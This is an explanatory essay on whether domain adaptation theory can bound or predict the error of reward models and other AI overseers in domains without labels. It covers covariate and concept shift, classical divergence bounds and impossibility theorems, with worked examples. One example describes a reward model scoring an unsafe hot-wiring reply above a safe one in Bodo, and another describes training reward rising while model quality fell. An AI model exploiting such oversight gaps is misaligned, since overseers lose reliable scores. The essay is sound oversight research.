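# Can domain adaptation theory predict when oversight signals generalize to domains without labels?

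## Overseeing a domain that has no reliable labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates how good a response to a prompt is with a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train, rank or check another model, usually a language model. It is one kind of overseer, which here means any model or person whose judgments are used to train, score or check another model.

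People can label only part of the work that language models do. They label what is short, in a language they read and in a field they know, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the rest. Domain adaptation theory, whose founding results date from 2007, studies the general problem of when a predictor trained on one distribution of examples stays accurate on another. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on an office mailbox, which is likely to mistake private letters for spam when it is moved to a personal mailbox. The question here is whether the theory can predict how accurately a reward model will score work that nobody has labelled.

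### From preference pairs to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI ran the procedure for its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set held some 33,000 prompts. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36.

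The Bradley–Terry model turns such pairs into scores. It gives each response a score r, and only the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one response to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Each labelled pair with winner w and loser l has a penalty of −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

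*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) took a request for a lesson in hot-wiring cars, with one safe reply and one unsafe reply, and translated it all from English into Hindi and Bodo, a much rarer Indian language. An open reward model then scored the three versions. In English and Hindi the safe reply scored higher, but in Bodo it scored −3.64 and the unsafe reply scored −2.45. The safe reply's lead in Bodo is therefore −3.64 − (−2.45) = −1.19, which gives it a σ(−1.19) = 1 / (1 + e^1.19) ≈ 23% chance of being the better reply under the model. If the training data had included a labelled pair like this one, the penalty would have been 1.46, about twice the 0.69 for a 50% prediction, and training would have pushed the two scores toward the right order, but that correction requires Bodo labels.

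It doesn't matter that both scores are negative, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave each difference, and so each probability, unchanged. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, gives an example of how much score levels can differ between datasets. One reward model gave the preferred responses in a dataset of chatbot conversations an average of 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In an older dataset of short exchanges, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The gaps are similar, but the levels are about 20 points apart. The average score in a new domain therefore doesn't show whether the reward model works well there. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

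Perfect accuracy is impossible because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. They also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labelers who supplied the training data and 69.6% on the others. Changing only the people, with the same kind of prompts and the same instructions, lowered accuracy by about three points.

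### Where labels run out

Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was English. The contractors had instructions to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service for simple foreign-language prompts. Because of this rule, labels are missing where the raters knew least, rather than at random. For rare languages, the obstacle is mostly cost. Annotators have to compare several responses to each prompt, and Ghosal and colleagues call collecting these comparisons at scale for low-resource Indian languages prohibitively expensive.

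Long expert work is also hard to label reliably, in any language. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. An expert needed over an hour to grade one comparison between finished pieces of work, and the experts still agreed with each other only 71% of the time. At an hour each, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take one person about 16 working years.

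For some work, reliable labels are scarce or unavailable at any price. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, estimated agreement was 53%, close to chance. After discussion and filtering for strong confidence and a clear gap in scores, 92 pairs remained, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model in the August 2026 tests matched the labels on 60% of these pairs. The filters make the benchmark usable, but they remove the pairs on which experts could not agree, which a real overseer would also have to judge.

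These problems don't arise where a program can check the answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for the language model Mellum 2 needed no reward model because every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check. Reward models are used for tasks that lack automatic checks, such as advice, essays, reports, and open-ended conversation.

Developers use reward models beyond their labels because the model being trained produces new responses at every step, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. Current practice goes further. *Rufus-Air* collected no new preferences and used an existing open reward model to score all the responses to 75,815 prompts. In an earlier attempt with a more varied set of prompts, HelpSteer3, the reward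 rose slowly while the model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. The developers also gave up on complex instructions and agent tasks, which the reward model could not assess reliably. They discovered the problem with HelpSteer3 by running the training and watching the benchmarks, but a working theory of transfer would have let them predict it.

### Source, target and two kinds of shift

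Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. The source domain has labelled data, and the target domain is where the predictor has to work. For a reward model, x is a prompt with two responses and y indicates which response is better. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, apply the same terms to oversight. In one case, the source is English preference pairs and the target is Korean, Thai or Chinese text. In another, the source is short fragments of argument and the target is long student essays.

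Any joint distribution over inputs and labels factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each label is to be right for a given input. Either can change between domains.

Under covariate shift, only the input distribution p(x) changes. Wu and Choudhury's language experiment comes close to this. They machine-translated questions and answers from Reddit, so apart from translation errors, the better answer in English should still be the better answer in Korean. The text is unfamiliar to the reward model, but the standard for judging answers is the one it learned. Real Korean users might want different things from an answer than Reddit's English-speaking voters do, and then the standard would change too.

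Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct label in the target domain. This happened within the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Suppose a user asks for a hot-wiring lesson, and one reply explains while the other declines. Labelers would prefer the explanation under the training instructions, but probably the refusal under the evaluation instructions. On pairs where the two sets of instructions disagree, a reward model that learned its source labels perfectly would be wrong every time in the target, and more source data would make an imperfect model wrong more often.

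Most real transfers mix the two. Between two datasets that both claim to measure helpfulness, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, list prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies as things that may differ. New prompts and styles change the inputs. New protocols and policies can change the labels. (The theory also knows a prior shift, in which the labels become more or less frequent. For preference pairs it hardly arises: if the order of the two responses is random, each label is right half the time in every domain.)

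Concept shift can also come from the reward model's internal representation. The model converts text into a vector of numbers and computes the reward from that vector. Suppose that for Bodo text the vector encodes length and punctuation but little of the meaning. A safe reply in Bodo and an unsafe reply in English could then have nearly the same vector, so the right label for that vector would depend on the language, even though the right label for each text has not changed. Covariate shift in the text therefore does not guarantee covariate shift in the representation.

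This distinction is important to what follows because nobody can check it from unlabelled data. Samples of target text show how p(x) has changed, but not whether p(y | x) has. Kouw and Loog leave concept shift out of their review because handling it requires labelled data from both domains, and they note that the assumption of equal p(y | x) cannot be verified in practice.

### Unlabelled examples, or none

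"No labels" can describe two situations. In the first, the developer has plenty of inputs from the target domain but no labels for them. Wu and Choudhury's method requires labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target. Most of the theory also requires unlabelled target data, because its central quantity is a divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and needs samples from both.

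In the other situation, no data from the target domain is available. Le and colleagues call this case zero-shot transfer and use no target examples at any stage of training. Oversight of future systems is partly like this, since nobody can sample the research proposals or legal briefs of a model that does not exist yet. We can only reason from similar cases, for instance by measuring transfer across a shift where labels exist and using the result to estimate transfer across the shift where they do not.

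Reinforcement learning falls between the two. Prompts are easy to collect in advance, but the responses come from the model being trained, and they change as it learns to produce the ones the reward model scores highly. Unlabelled responses from the first day of training therefore come from a different target distribution than responses from the last day. InstructGPT's developers could collect new comparisons on their latest model and retrain the reward model, but a team with no raters for the domain can't do this.

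### What a prediction would have to deliver

"Predict" can mean at least three things here, and a theory could manage one and fail the others.

The most demanding kind of prediction is a guarantee, such as "with 95% probability, this reward model misjudges at most 30% of target pairs". A guarantee succeeds if it meets two conditions. The developer must be able to compute it from source labels and unlabelled target data, using only assumptions that someone could defend for the case at hand. The error limit must also be low enough to be useful. A limit of 100% holds for any model, and for preference pairs a limit of 50% is no better than random guessing. The first condition is already hard to meet, since most of the error bounds in the catalogue that Redko and colleagues compiled contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

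A numerical estimate, such as "accuracy in the target will be about 68%", is a weaker claim than a guarantee because no proof supports it. It succeeds if it is usually close to the truth, and closer than simply assuming that target accuracy equals source accuracy. The test has to include targets where accuracy fell a long way, because that assumption works well everywhere else. How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested overseers on 160 pairs of long research reports. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a well-known reward model, picked the better report 68% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did so 82% of the time. An estimator that is typically off by fifteen points could not separate them, but one that is off by five usually could, so five points is a reasonable standard. Checking the estimate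 also takes more labels than one might expect, because even with 160 pairs the measured 68% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

A ranking predicts which source domain, or which of several trained overseers, will do best in the target domain. It succeeds if, across many combinations of source and target, its first choice performs nearly as well as the best one available and it beats the simple rule of choosing the reward model that scores highest on its own test set. With three sources, a random guess picks the best one a third of the time, so a few correct predictions are weak evidence. The simple rule can mislead. A reward model that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 did well on HelpSteer3's own test pairs but much worse on another helpfulness dataset.

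Accurate error estimates for every candidate source would also rank the sources. A ranking does not show how large the errors are, and the best of five sources for Bodo may still produce a reward model that scores the unsafe reply above the safe one. A guarantee sets an upper limit on each source's error, but it does not rank the sources, because the one with the lowest limit may not have the lowest error. A developer can use a good ranking to choose which labels to buy and a good estimate to decide whether to buy any, but only a guarantee would justify leaving the overseer unchecked.

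Nearly all the direct evidence concerns reward models, including those trained on a weaker model's labels instead of human ones. Other overseers matter at least as much, such as language models that developers prompt to act as judges, monitors that watch for misbehaviour, and human reviewers. Conclusions about these are inferences, and results from the research-report benchmark suggest caution. No conventional reward model there scored above 68% on pairs, while seven large general-purpose models acting as judges scored between 75% and 92%. Size alone does not explain the gap, since a reward model with 70 billion parameters reached only 66%. The labels may explain part of it. Liu and colleagues derived them from scores that two other language models gave against detailed rubrics, and human checkers then removed the cases where they flatly disagreed. Judges of the same type may have similar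 preferences to the models that set the answers, one of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as a judge near the top of the table. Even with a generous allowance for that, the two kinds of overseer performed very differently in the same new domain, so a result about one should not be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

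## Theorems that bound error in the new domain

Most theorems that can bound an overseer's error in a new domain extend a single inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved this inequality in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) for rules that give one of two answers, such as a reward model choosing the better of two responses.

### The inequality and its proof

Let h be a rule that answers every input with 0 or 1. For a reward model, 1 means that the first response scores higher. Let H be the class of rules that training could choose from, such as every possible setting of one network's weights. Write ε_S(h) for the share of source examples that h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) for the same share in the target domain. Then for every h in the class:

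ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

Held-out source labels are enough to measure ε_S(h).

The divergence d(HΔH) needs no labels at all. Take any two rules from the class and count how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules can produce:

d(HΔH) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

The HΔH distance ranges from 0 to 2, so half of it ranges from 0 to 1. Each region in HΔH is the set of inputs on which some pair of rules in H disagree. Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler bound that compares the domains on every possible set of inputs, but nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also includes differences between the domains that could not cause any rule in H to make an error.

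The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) over all rules h in the class. It is small when at least one rule does well in both domains.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that reaches λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target example, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. The divergence covers all pairs of rules, including h and h*. So P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(HΔH).
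3. Where the two rules disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong. So P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Combining these steps gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(HΔH) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where the last two terms sum to λ. Steps 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality, with the disagreement rate as the distance. The rate at which two rules disagree is at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with a third.

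Suppose a reward model misjudges 10% of source pairs, the rate at which any two rules in the class disagree differs by at most 15 percentage points between source and target, and h* is wrong on 2% of source pairs and 3% of target pairs. The bound on the reward model's target error is then 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. The reward model and h* disagree on at most 12% of source pairs, so they disagree on at most 27% of target pairs, and h*'s own errors add at most 3 points. A developer who could establish all three terms would know that the reward model gets at least 70% of target pairs right.

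Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of them would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible, which is reasonable because a rule that counts praise and complaints should work for both books and kitchenware. The assumption is less reasonable when the standard of judgment changes, because the bound accounts for concept shift through λ. If the inputs stay the same but the right answer flips on 30% of them, every rule is wrong about each of those inputs in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. InstructGPT's change from helpfulness in training to truthfulness in evaluation would count as concept shift.

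### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

The divergence looks more promising, since unlabelled text is cheap. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. Take equally many examples from each, mark the source examples 0 and the target examples 1, and train the classifier to predict the mark. If its error rate is e, then

distance = 2(1 − 2e)

To see why, let a be the classifier's error rate on target examples and b its error rate on source examples. It labels a share 1 − a of target examples and a share b of source examples as "target". The gap between these shares is 1 − a − b, which equals 1 − 2e because e is the average of a and b. The distance is twice this gap, so it is 0 for a coin flip (e = 0.5) and 2 for a perfect classifier (e = 0).

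The bound requires the best detector among the regions in HΔH, but finding even the best linear classifier is computationally intractable. Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier instead, which can only underestimate the divergence. A high estimate therefore shows that the bound is vacuous, but a low one doesn't show that it is useful, because training may have missed a better detector.

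The experiment used Amazon reviews of apparel as the target and reviews of other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin flip. The distances were still useful for ranking sources, since more distant sources gave higher error on apparel, but a comparison of at most four sources is weak evidence.

They also left out the theorem's term for sampling error, 4√((2d·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Their linear classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and each domain had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 9.7, although the quantity that the theorem bounds can't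 exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews per domain. If we assume that a reward model with 8 billion weights has a VC dimension of 8 billion, the same reduction would require about four quadrillion pairs per domain.

The bound proved more useful for choosing training data than for guaranteeing low error. Ben-David and colleagues extended the theorem to training on a mix of source labels and a few target labels, with a weight for each group. The weighting that minimised the bound also gave low error in their tests. With values chosen to resemble the review data, the extended bound predicts that once there are about 3,130 target labels, adding any number of source labels doesn't help. A developer could use this kind of prediction to decide how many labels to buy, even though the bound guarantees nothing about error at that scale.

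Wu and Choudhury's experiment with translated Reddit answers involves a shift from English to Korean. A classifier can separate the two languages by looking for Korean characters. Suppose it still misclassifies 2% of the answers, those that are mostly code, numbers or names. The distance is then 2(1 − 0.04) = 1.92, and half of that is 0.96. With a source error of 0.10 and a λ of 0.05, the bound on target error is 0.10 + 0.96 + 0.05 = 1.11, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

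That calculation assumes that the class H contains a constant function that answers 0 to every input. Any rule h disagrees with this function exactly where h answers 1, so every rule in H, including the detector of Korean, is also a disagreement region in HΔH. Most textbook classes contain such a function, so the bound is vacuous for them whenever one of their rules can recognise the domain. The bound would still be 1.11 even if the translation were perfect and the model were equally accurate in both languages.

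### Comparators in place of classifiers

A reward model can't produce a constant function, because its answer depends on which response scores higher, and swapping the responses swaps the answer. We call a rule with this property a comparator. When the order of the responses is random, every comparator answers 1 on half of the pairs in any domain, ignoring ties. A single comparator therefore can't detect whether a pair is in Korean, and a divergence that used single comparators would be zero for any two domains.

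But the bound uses disagreements between two comparators, and comparators that disagree on a pair still disagree after the swap. For preference pairs, the bound therefore depends on whether the class contains two comparators that agree on source pairs and disagree on target pairs, which the English–Korean calculation doesn't settle.

A class of fully fine-tuned networks probably contains two reward functions that rank every English pair the same way and every Korean pair in opposite ways. If the first is r, the second equals r on English text and −r on Korean text. A large network can easily represent the second, since it only has to recognise the script and flip a sign. Half the divergence is then 1, slightly worse than the 0.96 above. Ordinary training would very likely never produce the reversed model, but the theorem covers everything the class can represent, and nobody has a precise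 description of the smaller set that training reaches.

Suppose the developer freezes the network and trains only a linear head, a list of weights w that turns the network's feature vector φ into the reward w·φ. The comparison between responses a and b depends only on the sign of w·(φ(a) − φ(b)). If a feature marks only the language, it has the same value for both responses and cancels. A classifier trained on single responses would separate English from Korean almost perfectly, even though this feature can't affect which response gets the higher reward.

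Two toy cases show how much the divergence depends on the network's features. If the network records the quality of a response in one feature for all languages, and a language marker in another, then any two heads either agree on every pair or disagree on every pair, in both languages, so the divergence is 0. If instead it records English quality in one feature and Korean quality in another, the heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree on all English pairs and disagree on all Korean ones, so half the divergence is 1. Both heads are perfect in English, so English labels cannot distinguish them, even though one is always right in Korean and the other always wrong.

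Real features will fall between these cases. Suppose there are two features, and the differences φ(a) − φ(b) follow a normal distribution centred on zero in each language. The spread is the same along one direction, but along the other the Korean differences vary k times as much as the English ones. The largest gap in disagreement then works out as

½ d(HΔH) = (2/π) · (arctan √k − arctan(1/√k))

which is 0 for k = 1, 0.22 for k = 2 and 0.61 for k = 10. With a source error of 0.10 and a λ of 0.05, a twofold difference in spread gives a bound of 0.37, better than random guessing. Heads on shared features are therefore the one setting in which the classical bound has a fair chance of being informative. A developer can probe this without labels by training two heads together to agree on English pairs and disagree on Korean ones. Whatever gap they reach, apart from sampling error, is a lower limit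 on half the divergence. If two heads can't be driven apart, that is encouraging, but it is no proof, because the search may have missed a better pair.

A low divergence also does not show whether λ is small. If the frozen features don't capture the meaning of Korean text, every head could fail to distinguish the two languages and also do no better than chance on Korean.

### Noisy labels and the discrepancy distance

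Even when the two domains are identical, the bound is loose on preference data because people disagree so much. InstructGPT's reward model mispredicted about 28% of comparisons. If no comparator in the class can get below 25% error in either domain, λ is at least 0.50, and with zero divergence the bound is at least 0.28 + 0 + 0.50 = 0.78. The true target error is still 0.28, because the domains are identical.

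Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, had already found a way around this. Let h_S* be the best rule in the class for the source and h_T* the best for the target. Their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + P_S(h ≠ h_S*) + disc + P_S(h_S* ≠ h_T*)

Here disc is the discrepancy distance, which equals ½ d(HΔH) for right-or-wrong errors. The noise now enters only once, through ε_T(h_T*). If the trained reward model disagrees with the best source rule on 10% of pairs, the bound in the example above is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 = 0.35 instead of 0.78. Mansour and colleagues show that the older bound can be three times as large as theirs in an extreme case, though neither is always smaller. Two of the terms still require target labels. The first is ε_T(h_T*), the lowest error possible in the target. The second is P_S(h_S* ≠ h_T*), which compares the best source and target rules on source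 text but requires target labels to find the best target rule.

The discrepancy also works for graded errors, as long as the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. This condition excludes the logistic loss used to train reward models, but it allows the absolute difference between two predicted preference probabilities. With that loss, two reward models that give a response a 51% and a 49% chance of being better differ by 0.02, whereas under right-or-wrong error they differ by 1.

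A further result from the same work applies to a linear head on frozen features. It compares a head trained on source labels with one trained the same way on target labels. Under a standard penalty on large weights, their losses on any example differ by at most κσ√(disc/c), where disc is the discrepancy, κ limits the length of the feature vectors, σ limits how fast the loss can change, and c is the strength of the penalty. With κ = σ = 1 and c = 0.01, a discrepancy of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.1, while a discrepancy of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which is useless. The formula requires no target labels. But the result assumes that the class contains the true target rule and that source and target labels agree on the source sample, so there is no concept shift there. It also does not show how accurate the target-trained head would be, and measuring that takes target labels.

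### Averages and f-divergences

The reversed-in-Korean model ruins the bound for fine-tuned networks because the divergence takes the worst pair of rules. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, replaced the worst pair with the average pair. Let ρ be a probability distribution over models, for instance an equal chance of picking any of ten reward models that a developer trained from different random starts. Then

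average target error ≤ average source error + ½ dis + λ_ρ

where dis is the gap between the two domains in how often two models drawn from ρ disagree. It is never larger than ½ d(HΔH), and anyone with unlabelled pairs and the ten models can compute it. A freak model that no training run produces gets no weight.

The remaining term, λ_ρ, is the gap between the domains in how often two models drawn from ρ are wrong together. Germain and colleagues derive it from an exact identity, in which average error equals half the disagreement rate plus the rate of shared mistakes. Suppose the ten models have an average source error of 20%, disagree on 10% of source pairs, and are wrong together on 15%. In the target domain they disagree on 20% of pairs and are wrong together on 40%, so their average error is 10% + 40% = 50%, no better than chance. Without target labels, the developer would see only the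 20% source error plus half the rise in disagreement, or 25% in total, and feel reassured. The other 25 percentage points are λ_ρ, the rise in shared mistakes from 15% to 40%. Shared mistakes are a particular worry for reward models, because models trained on the same labels from the same base network are likely to learn the same biases, such as a preference for long answers.

Other authors changed the way of comparing the domains. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio between two probability distributions, and the best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, hold h fixed as the model under study and search only for the second rule h′. For KL, the simplest form of their bound is

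ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D) + λ

For right-or-wrong errors, if h and h′ disagree on a share q of source examples and p of target examples, D is the largest value of p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) over all h′. If that maximum occurs at q = 0.10 and p = 0.20, D is 0.044 and √(2D) is 0.30, while the gap between the disagreement rates is only 0.10. Pinsker's inequality implies that √(2D) is always at least twice the gap, so this form gives a weaker guarantee than holding h fixed and using the gap. For the reward model with a reversed twin, the gap is 1 and D is infinite.

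Wang and Mao correct an error in an earlier f-divergence theory by Acuna and colleagues, recover older KL bounds as special cases, and derive a training method that beat its predecessor on three standard benchmarks. Their bound still includes the joint error λ. They note that λ could be replaced with a cross-domain error, which is the smaller of two rates, how often the true source rule is wrong in the target and how often the true target rule is wrong in the source, but both λ and this replacement require knowledge of the target rule.

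Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to make λ easier to work with by replacing it with twice the model's own error on an equal mixture of source and target data. This removes the search for an ideal rule and halves the divergence term. The target half of the mixture has no labels, so they fill in pseudo-labels, which are a model's guesses. The error of those pseudo-labels in the target then becomes an extra term in the bound. If a reward model supplies its own pseudo-labels, the extra term is exactly the target error that the bound was meant to limit.

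A few bounds in the catalogue by Redko and colleagues have no such unknown term, but they have other requirements. One by Mansour and co-workers assumes that the target is a mixture of several labelled sources. Another, by Zhang and co-workers, compares the labels of the two domains, so it needs some target labels.

### Bounds that include concept shift

λ combines concept shift with label noise and the limits of the hypothesis class. Zhao and colleagues gave concept shift its own term in 2019. Their bound adds the source error, a divergence between the source and target inputs, and the average difference between the source labelling rule f_S and the target labelling rule f_T. The average is taken over source inputs or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller value.

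*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) identifies a flaw in that last term. Averaging the difference over target inputs requires a value of f_S for each of them. If the source contains only English, the source distribution doesn't determine the "source label" for a Korean pair, so f_S could have any value there and the term is arbitrary. Averaging over English inputs fails in the same way, because the target distribution doesn't determine f_T there.

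They avoid the problem by comparing labels at different inputs. A method called entropic optimal transport, a close relative of the Wasserstein distance, matches source examples to target examples so that the average distance between partners is small. The average distance (plus a small penalty that keeps the matching unique) measures covariate shift, and the average difference between the label distributions of matched partners measures concept shift. In the later version, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state the bound as

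ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h · L′ · (covariate shift) + L · (concept shift)

L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input. L limits how fast the loss can change with the label, and L′ limits how fast it can change with the output. For absolute error, L and L′ are both 1. The bound has no joint error term and no worst case over a class, and it covers noisy labels and numerical predictions as well as two-way choices.

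Its results on real data are mixed but respectable. On a contest dataset for predicting enzyme stability, Chen and Xia used 60 enzyme families as the source and treated each of 120 others as a target. The bounds were mostly just above the measured errors, and the split showed that concept shift was the main reason models failed on new families. On PACS, a set of pictures in different styles, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the test error during training.

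The bound is "estimable" in the sense that one can estimate it from labelled samples of both domains. This matters for oversight in domains without labels, because the algorithm takes target labels as an input. It uses them in the concept-shift term, which averages the difference between the labels of matched source and target examples.

Noise in preference labels would also inflate the estimate of concept shift. Chen and Xia's method compares single labels, so it counts random disagreement between raters as concept shift. They prove that this bias is small when labels are nearly free of noise, but preference labels are noisy. Suppose two InstructGPT labelers judge the same pairs, one as the source and the other as the target, and the method matches each pair with itself. If the labelers differ only by random noise, the two domains are the same and the true concept shift is zero, but the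 estimate would be their disagreement rate, about 0.27. Adding the reward model's source error of 0.28 gives an error bound of 0.55, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

With less noisy labels, the method could still help a developer find out whether a reward model failed in a new domain because the text was unfamiliar or because the standard of judgment was different. It can't replace the missing labels, and a developer who had them could score the reward model on them directly.

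## Theorems on what unlabelled data cannot establish

Nearly every bound in the theory contains λ or a substitute for it, and estimating either one requires target labels. A better proof could not remove this requirement, because the same unlabelled data are compatible with opposite target labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a developer has labelled English preference pairs and unlabelled Korean ones. In world A, Korean users judge responses much as English speakers do. In world B, their preference on every Korean pair is the reverse of what it is in world A. The English labels and the Korean text are identical in both worlds, so any training method produces the same reward model in both. If the model's error on Korean is e in world A, it is 1 − e in world B. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no method can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy on Korean. More English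 labels or Korean text would not help, because they too would be identical in both worlds.

*From Approximation to Emergence* generalizes this result to any set of inputs that occurs in the target but never in the source. The two worlds have opposite labels on that set and the same labels everywhere else. If the set makes up 30% of the target, any method's errors on it add up to 30 percentage points across the two worlds, so no method can guarantee a target error below 15%.

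The argument also rules out label-free estimates and rankings that are accurate in both worlds. A reward model that is 80% accurate on Korean in world A is 20% accurate in world B. Any label-free estimate of its accuracy is the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least 30 points in one of them. If one reward model is more accurate than another in world A, it is less accurate in world B, so any label-free ranking of the two is wrong in one world.

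We dismiss world B because of what we know about Korean speakers, which is not in the data. A milder version, in which Korean users reverse the English preference only where one reply is blunt and the other is polite, is harder to dismiss.

### Assumptions that fail to rescue adaptation

Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three common ones: a small HΔH divergence between the inputs, a small λ, and covariate shift. The classical bound gives a guarantee when the divergence and λ are both small. The paper proves that covariate shift, the most popular of the three, is not enough when combined with only one of the others. For each of these combinations, it constructs domains where, for any learner and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies both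 assumptions and gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

The construction for covariate shift with a small divergence places points along a line, alternating between source and target. In an example with 1,000 points from each domain, every source point has the label 0. The class H contains threshold rules, which answer 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between their cut-offs. The numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one, so half the divergence is 0.001. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both domains and so none can have two different labels. The learner sees the same data whether the target points all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. If they all have the label 1, λ is 0.999, and a threshold that fits the source perfectly is wrong on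 at least 99.9% of the target.

Covariate shift with a small λ is not enough either, as the earlier toy case shows. Its two linear reward heads agree on every English pair and disagree on every Korean one. Whichever head Korean preferences follow is perfect in both languages, so λ is 0 in either case. Even if the developer knows that a perfect head exists, they cannot tell from English labels which one it is.

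A stricter version of covariate shift also requires the source to give some probability to everything that occurs in the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that their results still hold under this condition, because the probability can be very small. If one source pair in a million resembles the target, a sample of 33,000 labelled source pairs has about a 3% chance of containing one that does.

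In practice, similar inputs often have similar labels, so the alternating points look contrived. But covariate shift only constrains the labels of inputs that occur in both samples, and two samples of long texts will rarely share any. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) adds very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, and assumes that a rule from a small class labels the target perfectly. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also shows that in some settings where these assumptions hold, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which reduces the number of source labels needed to its ordinary level.

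### Matching the domains can reverse the answers

When the divergence is large, the classical bound suggests training a network so that source and target have the same distribution in its internal representation, while keeping the source error low. This makes the first two terms of the bound small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the target error is still 100%.

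Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 have the label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 have the label 1. A rule that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains, so λ is 0 at the start.

Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart. But above 0.5, source points have the label 1 and target points have the label 0, and below 0.5 the labels are reversed. For example, the source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75 both become 0.75, with opposite labels. At every point, any rule is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 1. A rule with no source error is therefore wrong on the whole target. Matching the domains has raised λ from 0 to 1, and no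 one can detect this increase from the unlabelled data.

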